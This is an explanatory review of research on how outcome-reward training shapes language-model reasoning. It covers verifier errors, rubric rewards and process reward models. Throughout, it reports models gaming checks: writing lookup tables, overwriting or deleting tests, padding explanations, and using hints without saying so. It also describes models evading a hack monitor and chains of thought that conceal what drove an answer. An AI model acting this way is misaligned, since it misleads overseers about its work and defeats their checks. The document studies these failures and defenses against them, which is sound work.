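Newer models mostly take fewer shortcuts, whereas one might expect them to take more if outcome rewards steadily made shortcuts more common. The shortcut rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 and 3.1. Claude Opus's rate fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8. Many things change between versions besides the amount of outcome training, so these trends can't establish what effect the reward had.

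### Reasoning that the answer does not need

A sound derivation can still be idle, which is what the causal importance score of Yu and colleagues detects. Their sufficiency score, which compares a second model's answers with and without the question, can be written as

SR(q, t) = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

Here q is the question, t is the chain, t′ is the chain with the answer deleted, and ŷ is the second model's answer. Ideally, the model's answer depends on the chain even when the question is known, and the question adds no information about the answer once the chain is known.

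As the first section described, rewarding Qwen2.5-3B only for its final answers lowered each score on nearly half of the 40 tasks. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so on those the model had in effect chosen its answer before writing any reasoning.

On tasks where both scores ended low, the model trained to answer directly was on average about 5 points more accurate than the one that reasoned first. On the other tasks, the reasoning model was ahead by 18 points, so training seems to have left the chain of thought poor mainly where it didn't help the model answer. When the text doesn't affect whether the answer is right, its quality doesn't covary with the reward, so selection doesn't preserve it. In one run with Llama 3.2-3B on futoshiki, a number puzzle, the entire chain of thought shrank to "reasoning process here", the placeholder from the instructions.

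How the model reasons before outcome training also matters. For eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues collected worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini, and fine-tuned the small model to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. They then applied the same outcome training as before.

| Worked examples before RLVR | Final causal importance | Final sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
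| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Even two or eight examples helped somewhat. Both scores kept rising during the outcome training that followed. The same reward had eroded the chains of a model that began with vague plans, but it improved those of a model that began with concrete steps. Presumably the concrete steps made a right answer more likely, so the outcome training reinforced them.

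Their other remedy is to add the scores to the reward. Adding either score generally raised both. To check that the model wasn't just repeating the question in its chain of thought, they also measured sufficiency after deleting any paraphrase of the question, and sufficiency still rose.

But a chain can do well on these scores and still be wrong. One printed chain, from a model trained with the causal importance reward, is for a problem about swapping the digits of a binary string. It is mostly two long lists of numbers, with no sign of where they came from, and gives a final answer of 557 swaps.

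The same problem appears in their most encouraging result. When they trained on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. Yu and colleagues print a chain from the end of this run as an example of clearer, more detailed reasoning. The question asks for the area where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. This region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5. The model describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), two of which lie outside the region. It then calculates ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5 and receives full reward because the final answer is correct. The average gains in causal importance and sufficiency are real, but these measure how much the model uses its text and how easily another model can follow it, and neither requires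 the argument to be valid.

### Hints and hacks that models do not mention

A chain of thought can also mislead by leaving out what determined the answer. To test for this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer, and pick out the cases where the hint changes the model's response. They then check whether the chain mentions the hint. Anthropic published an influential study of this kind in 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026), that study and a later one found that outcome training often makes chains more revealing at first, but that the gains tend to level off or reverse.

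Models vary a lot in how often they disclose that a hint influenced their answer. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) gave two models graduate-level science questions with hints. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time.

They also included the hint during training. They trained Gemma 3 1B on arithmetic problems that came with the guess of "a Stanford professor", which was right 75% of the time. Copying the guess earns an average reward of 0.75, more than calculating does until the model's own accuracy passes 75%. The reward is the same whether the model admits to copying or invents a calculation, so it favours copying but gives the model no reason to admit it. With standard training, the model learned to use the hint but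 seldom mentioned it.

Jia and colleagues ran a similar experiment on reward hacking, in which models repaired faulty code and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. A model can pass by writing a lookup table of the expected outputs while its chain of thought describes searching for the bug. The researchers kept the reward the same and changed how training updates the model. One version stops training from directly strengthening attention from answer tokens to the prompt, which encourages the model to route information through the chain of thought. Across the arithmetic and code tasks, such changes made shortcuts and hacks more visible in the reasoning. This suggests that concealment depends partly on how training assigns credit within an attempt, even when the reward checks only the result.

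Models can also fail to disclose reasoning that they clearly used. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted text in models' reasoning and reliably changed their answers. When the planted reasoning was extreme, Qwen3-235B disclosed it only 17.9% of the time. The experiment tested models that were already trained, so it cannot show whether outcome rewards caused the failure to disclose.

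Xiong and colleagues tracked disclosure during training in two small models that already wrote long chains of thought, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1. A third model read each chain and judged whether an intervention such as a hint had influenced the answer. They calculated a score by multiplying the share of influenced answers that the third model identified as such by the share of uninfluenced answers that it identified as such. Random judgements would score at most 0.25, and judging 80% of each group correctly would score 0.64.

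Training on mathematics, code, science and instruction-following together raised the score by 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by another 0.09 over the next 500. With mathematics alone, the score rose by 0.11 and then fell by 0.04. The early figures are slightly inflated because they use the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps. Training on science alone lowered Qwen3-4B's score on some tests. Training on instructions with checkable constraints helped most consistently, even when it came after the rest of the training, and brought Qwen3-4B to a peak of 0.639.

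This is good evidence that outcome rewards don't always make models less open. But the gains did not track accuracy. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, raising the length limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens slightly improved performance but lowered the average score from 0.36 to 0.29. The score was 0.21 after training on problems that the model usually failed, and 0.39 after training on easy ones. In checkpoints with higher scores, attention to the prompt also tended to be stronger, and attention from the answer to the reasoning weaker. Xiong and colleagues warn that the reasoning in such models could be a convincing rationalisation. But when they altered the end of Qwen3-4B's reasoning, its answer generally followed the change more faithfully at the checkpoints with higher scores.

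### The dispute over what RLVR improves

Researchers also debate whether RLVR teaches models to reason better at all. The debate began in 2025, when Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their base models on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models did better with hundreds. Yue and colleagues inferred that RLVR makes existing lines of reasoning more likely but adds no new ones.

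Wen and colleagues reply that pass@k counts lucky answers, since a base model that gets 1,024 tries at a problem may reach the right number by bad reasoning. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought were correct, and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each chain several times. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B beat its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every k up to 1,024. Memorised answers can't explain the 2025 result, because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The gap was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

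With that many attempts, even a fairly accurate judge is likely to pass some unsound solutions. But these mistakes should mostly raise the score of the model that more often reaches right answers by bad reasoning, which here was the base model, so the real gap may be larger than the measured one.

Wen and colleagues also ran a similar training procedure and tracked the share of right answers that had correct chains. This share rose from the first steps and kept rising, the opposite of the guessing example. After 180 steps, almost all of the model's answers to the easier training questions were right, but a substantial fraction of its responses to them still contained flawed reasoning. An outcome reward can do little to remove these flaws once every attempt in a group is right.

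In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) takes a position between the two sides. Yang compared 20 released models, with up to 32 billion parameters, with the models they were trained from. In 16 cases, the starting model already finished nearly all its answers within the token limit used in training. Those 16 trained models all became more reliable on physics problems, although their training had mostly been in mathematics. They rarely solved problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts, and the net gain from such problems was at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set.

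Yang then had a model identify the reasoning steps that made the difference on a random sample of problems where the trained model did better. It found 26. All of them also appeared in the starting model's attempts, but in 17 cases the starting model's wrong attempts had stated the step without carrying it through. So training seems to have improved these models' reasoning by teaching them to follow through on ideas they already had, even if it added few new ones.

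The conflicting findings on the quality of reasoning come from quite different experiments.

| Study | Starting model | Training tasks | Quality measured | Result of answer-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, tuned to follow instructions | 40 puzzles and short problems | Use of the chain and sufficiency | Each fell on nearly half the tasks |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B base | Mathematics | Validity | Rose |
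| Mang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B base | Mathematics | Validity | Much lower than with a rubric reward |
| Xiong and colleagues | Two small reasoning models | Mathematics, code, science, instructions | Disclosure of hints | Usually rose early, depending on the data |
| Jia and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B | Arithmetic with hints | Disclosure of hints | Model used hints but seldom mentioned them |

The studies differ most clearly in whether the task requires written reasoning. Yu and colleagues' scores fell on puzzles that the model could learn to answer directly and rose on hard mathematics, where it needed to write out its working. Wen and colleagues tested competition problems with a much larger model, so it makes sense that they found improvement. The starting chains probably matter too, given how much 64 worked examples changed later training.

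Wen et al. and Mang et al. measured the same quality on similar problems but made different comparisons, so both results could easily be true of the same model. Outcome training can raise the share of sound solutions above the base model's and still leave it far below what a rubric reward would achieve.

The two studies probably differ on disclosure because of what their training data rewarded. Jia and colleagues put the hint in the training problems, so models were rewarded thousands of times for using it without saying so. Xiong and colleagues trained on ordinary problems and introduced hints only in the tests. Their results are more relevant to developers with clean training data, while those of Jia and colleagues are more relevant to developers whose training tasks contain exploitable clues.

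The measures also capture different things, so improvement on one doesn't rule out decline on another. To check whether an outcome reward is likely to shape the reasoning on a particular task, developers can use Yu and colleagues' control and train a copy of the model to answer without written reasoning. If the copy does just as well, the reward does little to keep the original's written reasoning sound.

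## Checkers that accept wrong work

The last section assumed that the checker judges every final answer correctly, but real checkers make mistakes. A checker gives a false positive when it accepts wrong work, such as a program that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs, and a false negative when it rejects correct work, such as an answer of 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2.

When a checker accepts wrong work (a false positive), training makes the model more likely to produce such work, whereas rejecting correct work wastes a good attempt. The harm from false positives depends less on how often the checker errs than on whether the model can trigger the same error again.

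### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at random with probability a and rejects right answers at random with probability b. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the benefit of being right shrinks from 1 to

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

Youden's index is the share of right answers a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. While the index is positive, right answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, so training pushes in the same direction as it would with a perfect checker, but less strongly. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the index is 0.8 and learning should take roughly a quarter longer.

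Systematic errors are different because a particular kind of wrong output passes every time. Suppose that in 6% of its attempts at programming problems, a model writes a lookup table of the expected outputs for the visible tests, which is never a right solution. In the other 94% it tries to solve the problem, and 40 of those 94 attempts are right. One checker accepts each wrong program with a probability of 10%. Another accepts every lookup table and no other wrong program. Both accept 10% of wrong programs at the start, so an audit that only counted errors would rate them equally. Here is what ten steps of the simplified training rule from the section on Goodhart's law would do, with η = 1, new problems at every step and no improvement in the model's real attempts:

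| | Start | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables | 6% | 0.1% | 85% |
| Right programs | 40% | 43% | 6% |
| Programs accepted | 46% | 48% | 92% |

A developer who saw only the acceptance rate would choose the second checker.

### Lists in place of rules

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a systematic error of this kind in inductive reasoning, where a model has to infer a general rule from examples. Their tasks describe trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. A good answer might be "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". But a checker that only tests whether the answer labels these trains correctly will also accept "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound", which contains no rule.

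An answer that lists specific trains instead of stating a general rule can be caught by renaming the trains and cars and testing the same answer again. A real rule still works, but a list fails because it refers to names, such as train 0, that no longer exist. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the original test and fails the renamed one.

GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained with RLVR, produced shortcuts, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral produced none. The two groups differ in many ways besides RLVR, so this comparison is only suggestive. GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Shortcuts were much more common on hard tasks, with 458 in the upper ten difficulty levels and 40 in the lower ten.

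Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of one base model with the Olmo 3 recipe, changing only the checker. When the checker tested labels, a gap between scores on the original and renamed tasks opened midway through training and kept widening, but the gap stayed near zero when the checker used renamed tasks. So the checker's false positives caused the shortcut, at least in this domain.

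Some of GPT-5's answers made the list look like a rule, in effect "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1, or car 1_1, or ...". Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured concealment. A simpler explanation is that the task required a rule, so the model put its list in that format.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

A growing number of false positives doesn't always reduce the number of right answers, because training may be replacing rejected attempts with both. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when it does. Let p be the share of responses that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Assume that the checker never rejects a right response. The share of right responses is then p(1 − q), and it changes at the rate

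(1 − q) · dp/dt − p · dq/dt

The first term is the gain in correctness from more responses passing, and the second is the loss from a larger share of the passing responses being wrong. Reward hacking occurs when the second term is larger. In the first training step of the lookup-table example, the rise in p adds about 1.6 percentage points to the share of correct programs, but the rise in q subtracts about 2.8, so the share falls from the start.

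They also derived when q itself grows. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make right, wrongly accepted and rejected responses more probable. If the policy follows the exact gradient of the reward, q grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term is positive if moving from rejected responses towards right ones also favours wrongly accepted responses over right ones. For example, learning to write tidier code might help with real solutions but help more with lookup tables. The second term can't be negative, and it grows with q if the directions are fixed, so an increase in wrongly accepted responses can lead to further increases.

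The share of accepted responses that are wrong at the start therefore affects whether correctness rises or falls. In a small simulation, correctness rose throughout when this share was 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

Moya and colleagues then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and the earlier ones wrong. By the end of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. Before this training, the researchers had deliberately taught the model to copy the hint in some of its examples, so the result is an extreme case and does not show how far hacking usually goes.

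They also proved that a developer can't detect the problem from the training record, because the prompts, responses and rewards would be exactly the same if every accepted response were right. The developer needs other information, such as audits that check accepted responses properly. When Moya and colleagues audited a random quarter of accepted responses and used the results to reduce the hacks they found, 95.2% of responses ended up correct.

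Hacks can also enter through the examples that a model imitates before reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues gave models two files. One contained a puzzle that required combining numbers to reach a target, and the other contained the test for the solution. The model could rewrite both files and earned the reward if the test it returned passed.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on all of the roughly 15,600 o4-mini solutions that passed, including the 1.2% or so that had passed by cheating. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated more than 96% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B still almost never cheated. The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B overwrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without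 examples, changed the target to a number it could reach.

Filtering examples by whether they pass is common, but it can't remove these hacks because the filter has the same flaw as the reward. Khalifa and colleagues also found that cheating could displace skill a model already had. Some models stopped solving puzzles they had been solving properly.

### Scoring stated reasons exactly

These experiments measure whether the answer is right. The quality of the reasons behind it is much harder to measure, because a person or another model usually has to judge them. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a setting in which a program can compute that quality exactly.

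Their models explain the decisions of policy gates, which are programs that decide whether an AI agent may use a tool. A gate checks ten features of a request, such as the tool, the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains passwords. It allows or blocks the request according to the first rule that matches. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a computer can work out the gate's decision for all of them. The model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

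A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing those features guarantees the decision, whatever values the others take. It is minimal if dropping any feature removes the guarantee. Suppose a gate checks ten features, and it blocks interns from sending anything to public websites and blocks everyone from sending passwords. If an intern tries to send a password to a public website, the role and destination together are one minimal sufficient reason for the block, and the password alone is another. Citing all ten features would also be sufficient, but most would be irrelevant.

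The exact reward combines precision and recall. Precision P is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall R is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites, using whichever reason gives the highest share. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

with deductions for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. One model cited eight features when only three mattered. Its recall was 1, but its precision was 3/8, for a score of 0.55.

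Arunkumar and colleagues call this score faithfulness. It measures whether the reasons are true of the gate. Because the model already has the decision, the score does not measure whether a chain of thought reveals how the model reached its own answer.

They replaced the exact reward with seven kinds of flawed verifier and measured how often each one ranked the worse of two explanations higher (its selection error), counting a tie as half an error. They used prepared explanations whose cited features they knew, so the measurement didn't require a trained model. They also recorded whether each verifier scored explanations too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

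They then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against each verifier, starting from a true score of 0.731. Where two final scores appear below, they come from separate runs.

| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | Average gap from true score | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact faithfulness | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency of the cited features | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
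| Recall without precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| The right decision word only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Faithfulness, misreading 5% of features at random | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| The same, misreading 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The same, misreading 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Faithfulness to a gate with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Faithfulness, treating related features as one | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
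| Faithfulness, with Claude Haiku picking out the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The exact reward raised faithfulness to an average of 0.871. Under the sufficiency reward, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model padded its explanations with extra features, because adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient. The average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations didn't get longer, so a developer watching for wordiness would have missed the padding. Rewarding recall without precision had the same effect.

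The reward for the decision word failed differently, by giving no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all the attempts in a group usually scored the same. Faithfulness drifted down slightly to 0.714, compared with 0.871 under the exact reward.

Some verifiers often gave the wrong score but rarely ranked a worse explanation above a better one. When the verifier's copy of the gate was missing one rule, its scores were more than 0.3 below the true ones by the end of training, yet the model learned about as well as with the exact reward. This is expected in GRPO-style training, which subtracts the group average from each score.

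Random misreadings did little harm at a rate of 5%, but at 15% and 30% the model ended up worse than it had started. With ten features, a 15% rate corrupts the reading of about 80% of explanations. Training stability also mattered. In an earlier version of the training procedure, which did not limit the size of each update, the run with 15% noise collapsed to 0.083.

Selection error and the direction of the gap together predict most of this pattern. Every verifier with a selection error of 0.09 or less did little or no harm. The sufficiency reward and the 15% noise had nearly the same selection error, but only the sufficiency reward, which was optimistic, led to padding. Under the noise, which was pessimistic, the average number of cited features fell from 5.8 to 4.3 in one run and rose only from 3.9 to 4.5 in the other. To predict whether training will stall, a developer also needs a short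 trial run to see how often every attempt in a group gets the same score.

The evidence that selection error predicts hacking is slightly weaker than this suggests, because Arunkumar and colleagues computed the selection errors in the table after the first set of runs had finished. However, an audit before training gave similar figures for the main cases, including 0.208 for sufficiency and 0.504 for the decision word. The Claude Haiku verifier was also a useful test. It initially scored the model's explanations at 0.884 when their true score was 0.731, so the researchers informally expected hacking. Its low selection error suggested that hacking was unlikely, and the verifier did no measurable harm.

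They also fitted a formula for the size of the damage, meaning how far a run ended below the runs with the exact reward:

damage ≈ β · s · u

Here s is the selection error and u is the share of steps in which scores differed within the group. The best value of β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, which suggests that optimism is 2.3 times as harmful, though this ratio depends on adjusting for u. The sufficiency reward did almost the same total damage (0.20 and 0.23) as 15% noise (0.19 and 0.22), but in fewer updates, because about 40% of the steps in the sufficiency runs produced no difference in scores.

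The size of the damage did not replicate. When the researchers rebuilt the experiment in different software and with a second family of models, the damage from the sufficiency reward ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. They tested several explanations, including the number of trainable parameters and numerical precision, and none accounted for the difference. The sufficiency reward still did some damage in all ten new runs, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage per unit of selection error, but the estimated ratio of 3.2 could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10.5.

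The experiment is good evidence about which flaws lead to which failures, but not about how bad those failures will be in a larger model, because no model tested had more than about 4 billion parameters. The results also show that a single score can mislead. On real access policies that the model had not seen before, the padded explanations had the highest F1 of any version tested, 0.779, because their nearly perfect recall outweighed their poor precision.

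### Rubrics and the models that apply them

For open-ended questions, such as medical ones, developers often write a rubric. A language model decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the model judges that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. The rubric reward that reduced miracle steps in mathematics worked on a similar principle. But splitting quality into criteria gives the verifier many small decisions to get wrong.

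Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they had three frontier models check the criteria that the verifier had newly credited. They counted a credit as exploitation only if all three models rejected it.

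| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science ones. Exploitation was much higher because it counts only new credits, and training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier kept improving.

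Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims the response never stated, or gave credit for being on the right topic. In about 17% of cases, the verifier credited a claim even though a required rationale, contrast or qualification was missing. A model trained with such a verifier is rewarded for conclusions even when it omits the reasoning that should support them.

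Even a perfect verifier can't enforce a criterion that is missing from its rubric. In one comparison, judges who applied the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger verifier, while judges without the rubric preferred the model before training. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics rewarded including things more than getting them right, though their evidence for this is correlational.

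*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed with deliberately biased judges, so that researchers can watch hacking begin. To prevent hacking, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes dropping a random part of the rubric at every training step, which makes simple templates less reliable for scoring well. Dropping criteria might discourage a model from tailoring responses to particular ones, but it can't add a criterion that the full rubric lacks.

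### Are noisy checkers good enough?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye argued in 2026 that an imperfect verifier is good enough. As Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) describe it in *Wrong the Same Way*, they found that when the verifier's error rate was 20% or less, a model's reward on held-out problems stayed within one point of the reward it reached with a clean verifier. Li, Pandey and Chen also cite a theoretical paper by Rad and colleagues concluding that noise affects how fast a model learns but not what it eventually learns, as long as Youden's index is positive. A third study, by Zhang, compared leaky and repaired software tests and suggested that the base model already wrote the same wrong programs as its trained version.

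Egashira and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they introduced systematic errors in arithmetic. Training sometimes only slowed, but in other cases it stalled or collapsed, and the overall error rate did not predict which would happen.

Much of this disagreement is about different kinds of error. In the first example in this section, both checkers start with the same error rate, but only the systematic errors make lookup tables spread. Li and colleagues add that even a systematic error may fade if it applies to only a few questions.

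The policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty multiplies the original probability of every accepted response to a question by the same factor, so the mix of right and wrong among accepted responses stays the same. In this idealised case, a model inherits its hacks, and training does not amplify them relative to correct responses. But real training changes parameters that the model uses for every question. If the checker rejects a particular wrong answer on many questions, training lowers that answer's probability even on the questions where the checker accepts it. If the checker accepts it on most questions, training on each of those questions also raises its probability on the others.

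Li and colleagues tested this with a tiny network that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. The checker accepted the right product and one wrong answer for each question, and at the start 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced that share to 2.5% when each question had a different wrong answer. When all the questions accepted the same wrong answer, the share rose to 16.0% on average, and true accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 97.4% when the wrong answers differed. The share ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten runs with the same wrong answer, and at a higher learning rate the average was far above the starting level. Giving every question its own copy of the network removed the effect.

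This affects which of a checker's errors are most worth fixing. In another experiment, the checker accepted one wrong answer shared across questions and a separate wrong answer for each question. Rejecting the shared answer eliminated exactly as many errors as rejecting all the separate ones, but it left the model 8 percentage points more accurate, or 38 at the higher learning rate.

The results might explain the dispute, since faults in one problem's tests are usually specific to that problem, while overwriting a test file works on every problem. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and haven't tested it on language models. Their network had only about 100,000 parameters, and the answers had two digits.

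The claim that noisy checkers are good enough is therefore plausible when they judge final answers and their errors are random. It doesn't extend to errors that a model can trigger at will. It may not extend to checkers that score reasons either, since the explanations of the policy gates were worse after training with 15% noise than before.

### Confining what a model learns from hacks

A developer whose monitor detects some hacks can subtract reward when it flags one. The monitor then becomes part of the reward, so the hacks it misses are still rewarded. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, showed this with Qwen3-8B in a version of Countdown-Code. Their monitor caught every attempt that replaced the test with a trivial one but missed all other hacks. Without a penalty, the model replaced the test in most attempts. The penalty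 stopped this, so the monitor would have flagged nothing, but in about 26% of attempts the model deleted the check that the solution uses each number only once.

An alternative, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), leaves the reward alone and uses the monitor to decide which parts of the model learn from each attempt. Before training, developers freeze the original model and add two sets of new parameters, "retain" and "forget". Both sets are active while the model attempts the task. If the monitor flags an attempt, only the forget set learns from it, at double strength. Otherwise both sets learn. After training, the developers delete the forget set. Because evading the monitor earns no extra reward, the model has no incentive to hide its hacks.

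The retain set must also work on its own, so GRAFT trains it separately on similar tasks that don't allow hacking. For Countdown-Code, Ward and colleagues used ordinary programming problems.

Before the forget set was deleted, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, hacking of every type was close to zero, and on a version of the puzzles that didn't allow cheating, the model solved about 16 percentage points more than at the start. When both sets learned from every attempt, the model still hacked about 22% of the time after the deletion, so most of the reduction came from routing the updates.

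However, the undetected hacks never became common during the GRAFT run, probably because replacing the test was easy and still earned full reward, which left little to gain from other hacks. If the easiest hack had been one that the monitor always missed, both sets would have learned it, and deleting one set would not have removed it. In six toy tasks with a much smaller model, detecting some forms of a hack was enough to suppress the others, but in those tasks Ward and colleagues also penalised flagged hacks when training the retain set alone.

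Hu, Ward and colleagues acknowledge in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026), a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, that their experiments involved only small models and simple monitors. They measured how often the models hacked and how often they solved the puzzles, but not whether their reasoning was valid. To use GRAFT against a habit like crossing out the sixes in 16/64, a developer would need a monitor that recognises at least some invalid steps, as well as training problems on which such steps are never rewarded.

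## Scoring each step of the reasoning

One way to stop a model from simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the sixes is to score its steps as well as its answer. A process reward model takes the question and the solution so far, then scores the latest step. If crossing out the sixes gets a low score, training can make that step less likely even when the answer is right.

### Training a step scorer

Developers collect solutions, split them into steps and label each step. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, describe the usual method. If y is a step's label (1 for good, 0 for bad) and r is the model's score for that step, training minimises the average of

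−y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r)

which is lowest when r equals the probability that the label is 1.

People can supply the labels. Lightman et al. (2024) released 800,000 of them with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, but these cover only 12,000 problems (Rahman, Gorantla et al., 2025, *ScalePRM*). A cheaper method is to have a model finish the solution many times from each step and count how often it reaches the right answer. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) distinguishes labels for a step's correctness from labels for its value, meaning the probability that it leads to the right answer. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 always leads to the right answer, 1/4, so the step's value is 1 even though it is invalid. Value labels, like outcome rewards, therefore miss invalid steps that lead to the right answer. Rahman and colleagues found a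 similar problem when they showed the right answer to the model that did the labelling. The model accepted flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejected sound steps in solutions that didn't.

Early results favored scoring steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems. When a reward model picked the best of several attempts, scoring steps instead of outcomes lowered the share of wrong answers only slightly, from 14.8% to 14.1%, but reduced reasoning errors from 4.4% to 3.5%. They recommended outcome feedback where developers have a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback elsewhere. On the harder MATH benchmark, Lightman et al. had reward models choose among 1,860 attempts at each problem. The step scorer chose a correct answer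 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome scorer.

These figures come from choosing among attempts a model had already written. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes in response to the scores, so it can learn to produce text unlike the scorer's training data.

### Combining the scores

Training has to combine the scores for a solution's steps into something to maximise. Suppose a model has to reduce 26/68. The right answer is 13/34, but the model restates the problem, crosses out the sixes to get 2/8, then reduces 2/8 to 1/4. A scorer that judges each step separately gives these steps 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. The model could instead split the last operation into ten trivial steps ("the top is 2", "the bottom is 8", "both are even" and so on), each scoring 0.9, or it could restate the problem and stop.

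| Solution | Average | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Last step split into ten | 0.84 | 10.1 | 0.2 |
| Restates the problem and stops | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Splitting valid steps into smaller ones raises the average score because the invalid step becomes a smaller share of the steps. It raises the sum even more, and would do so in a solution with no errors too. Splitting doesn't raise the minimum, but a model can get the highest minimum by never attempting anything it could get wrong.

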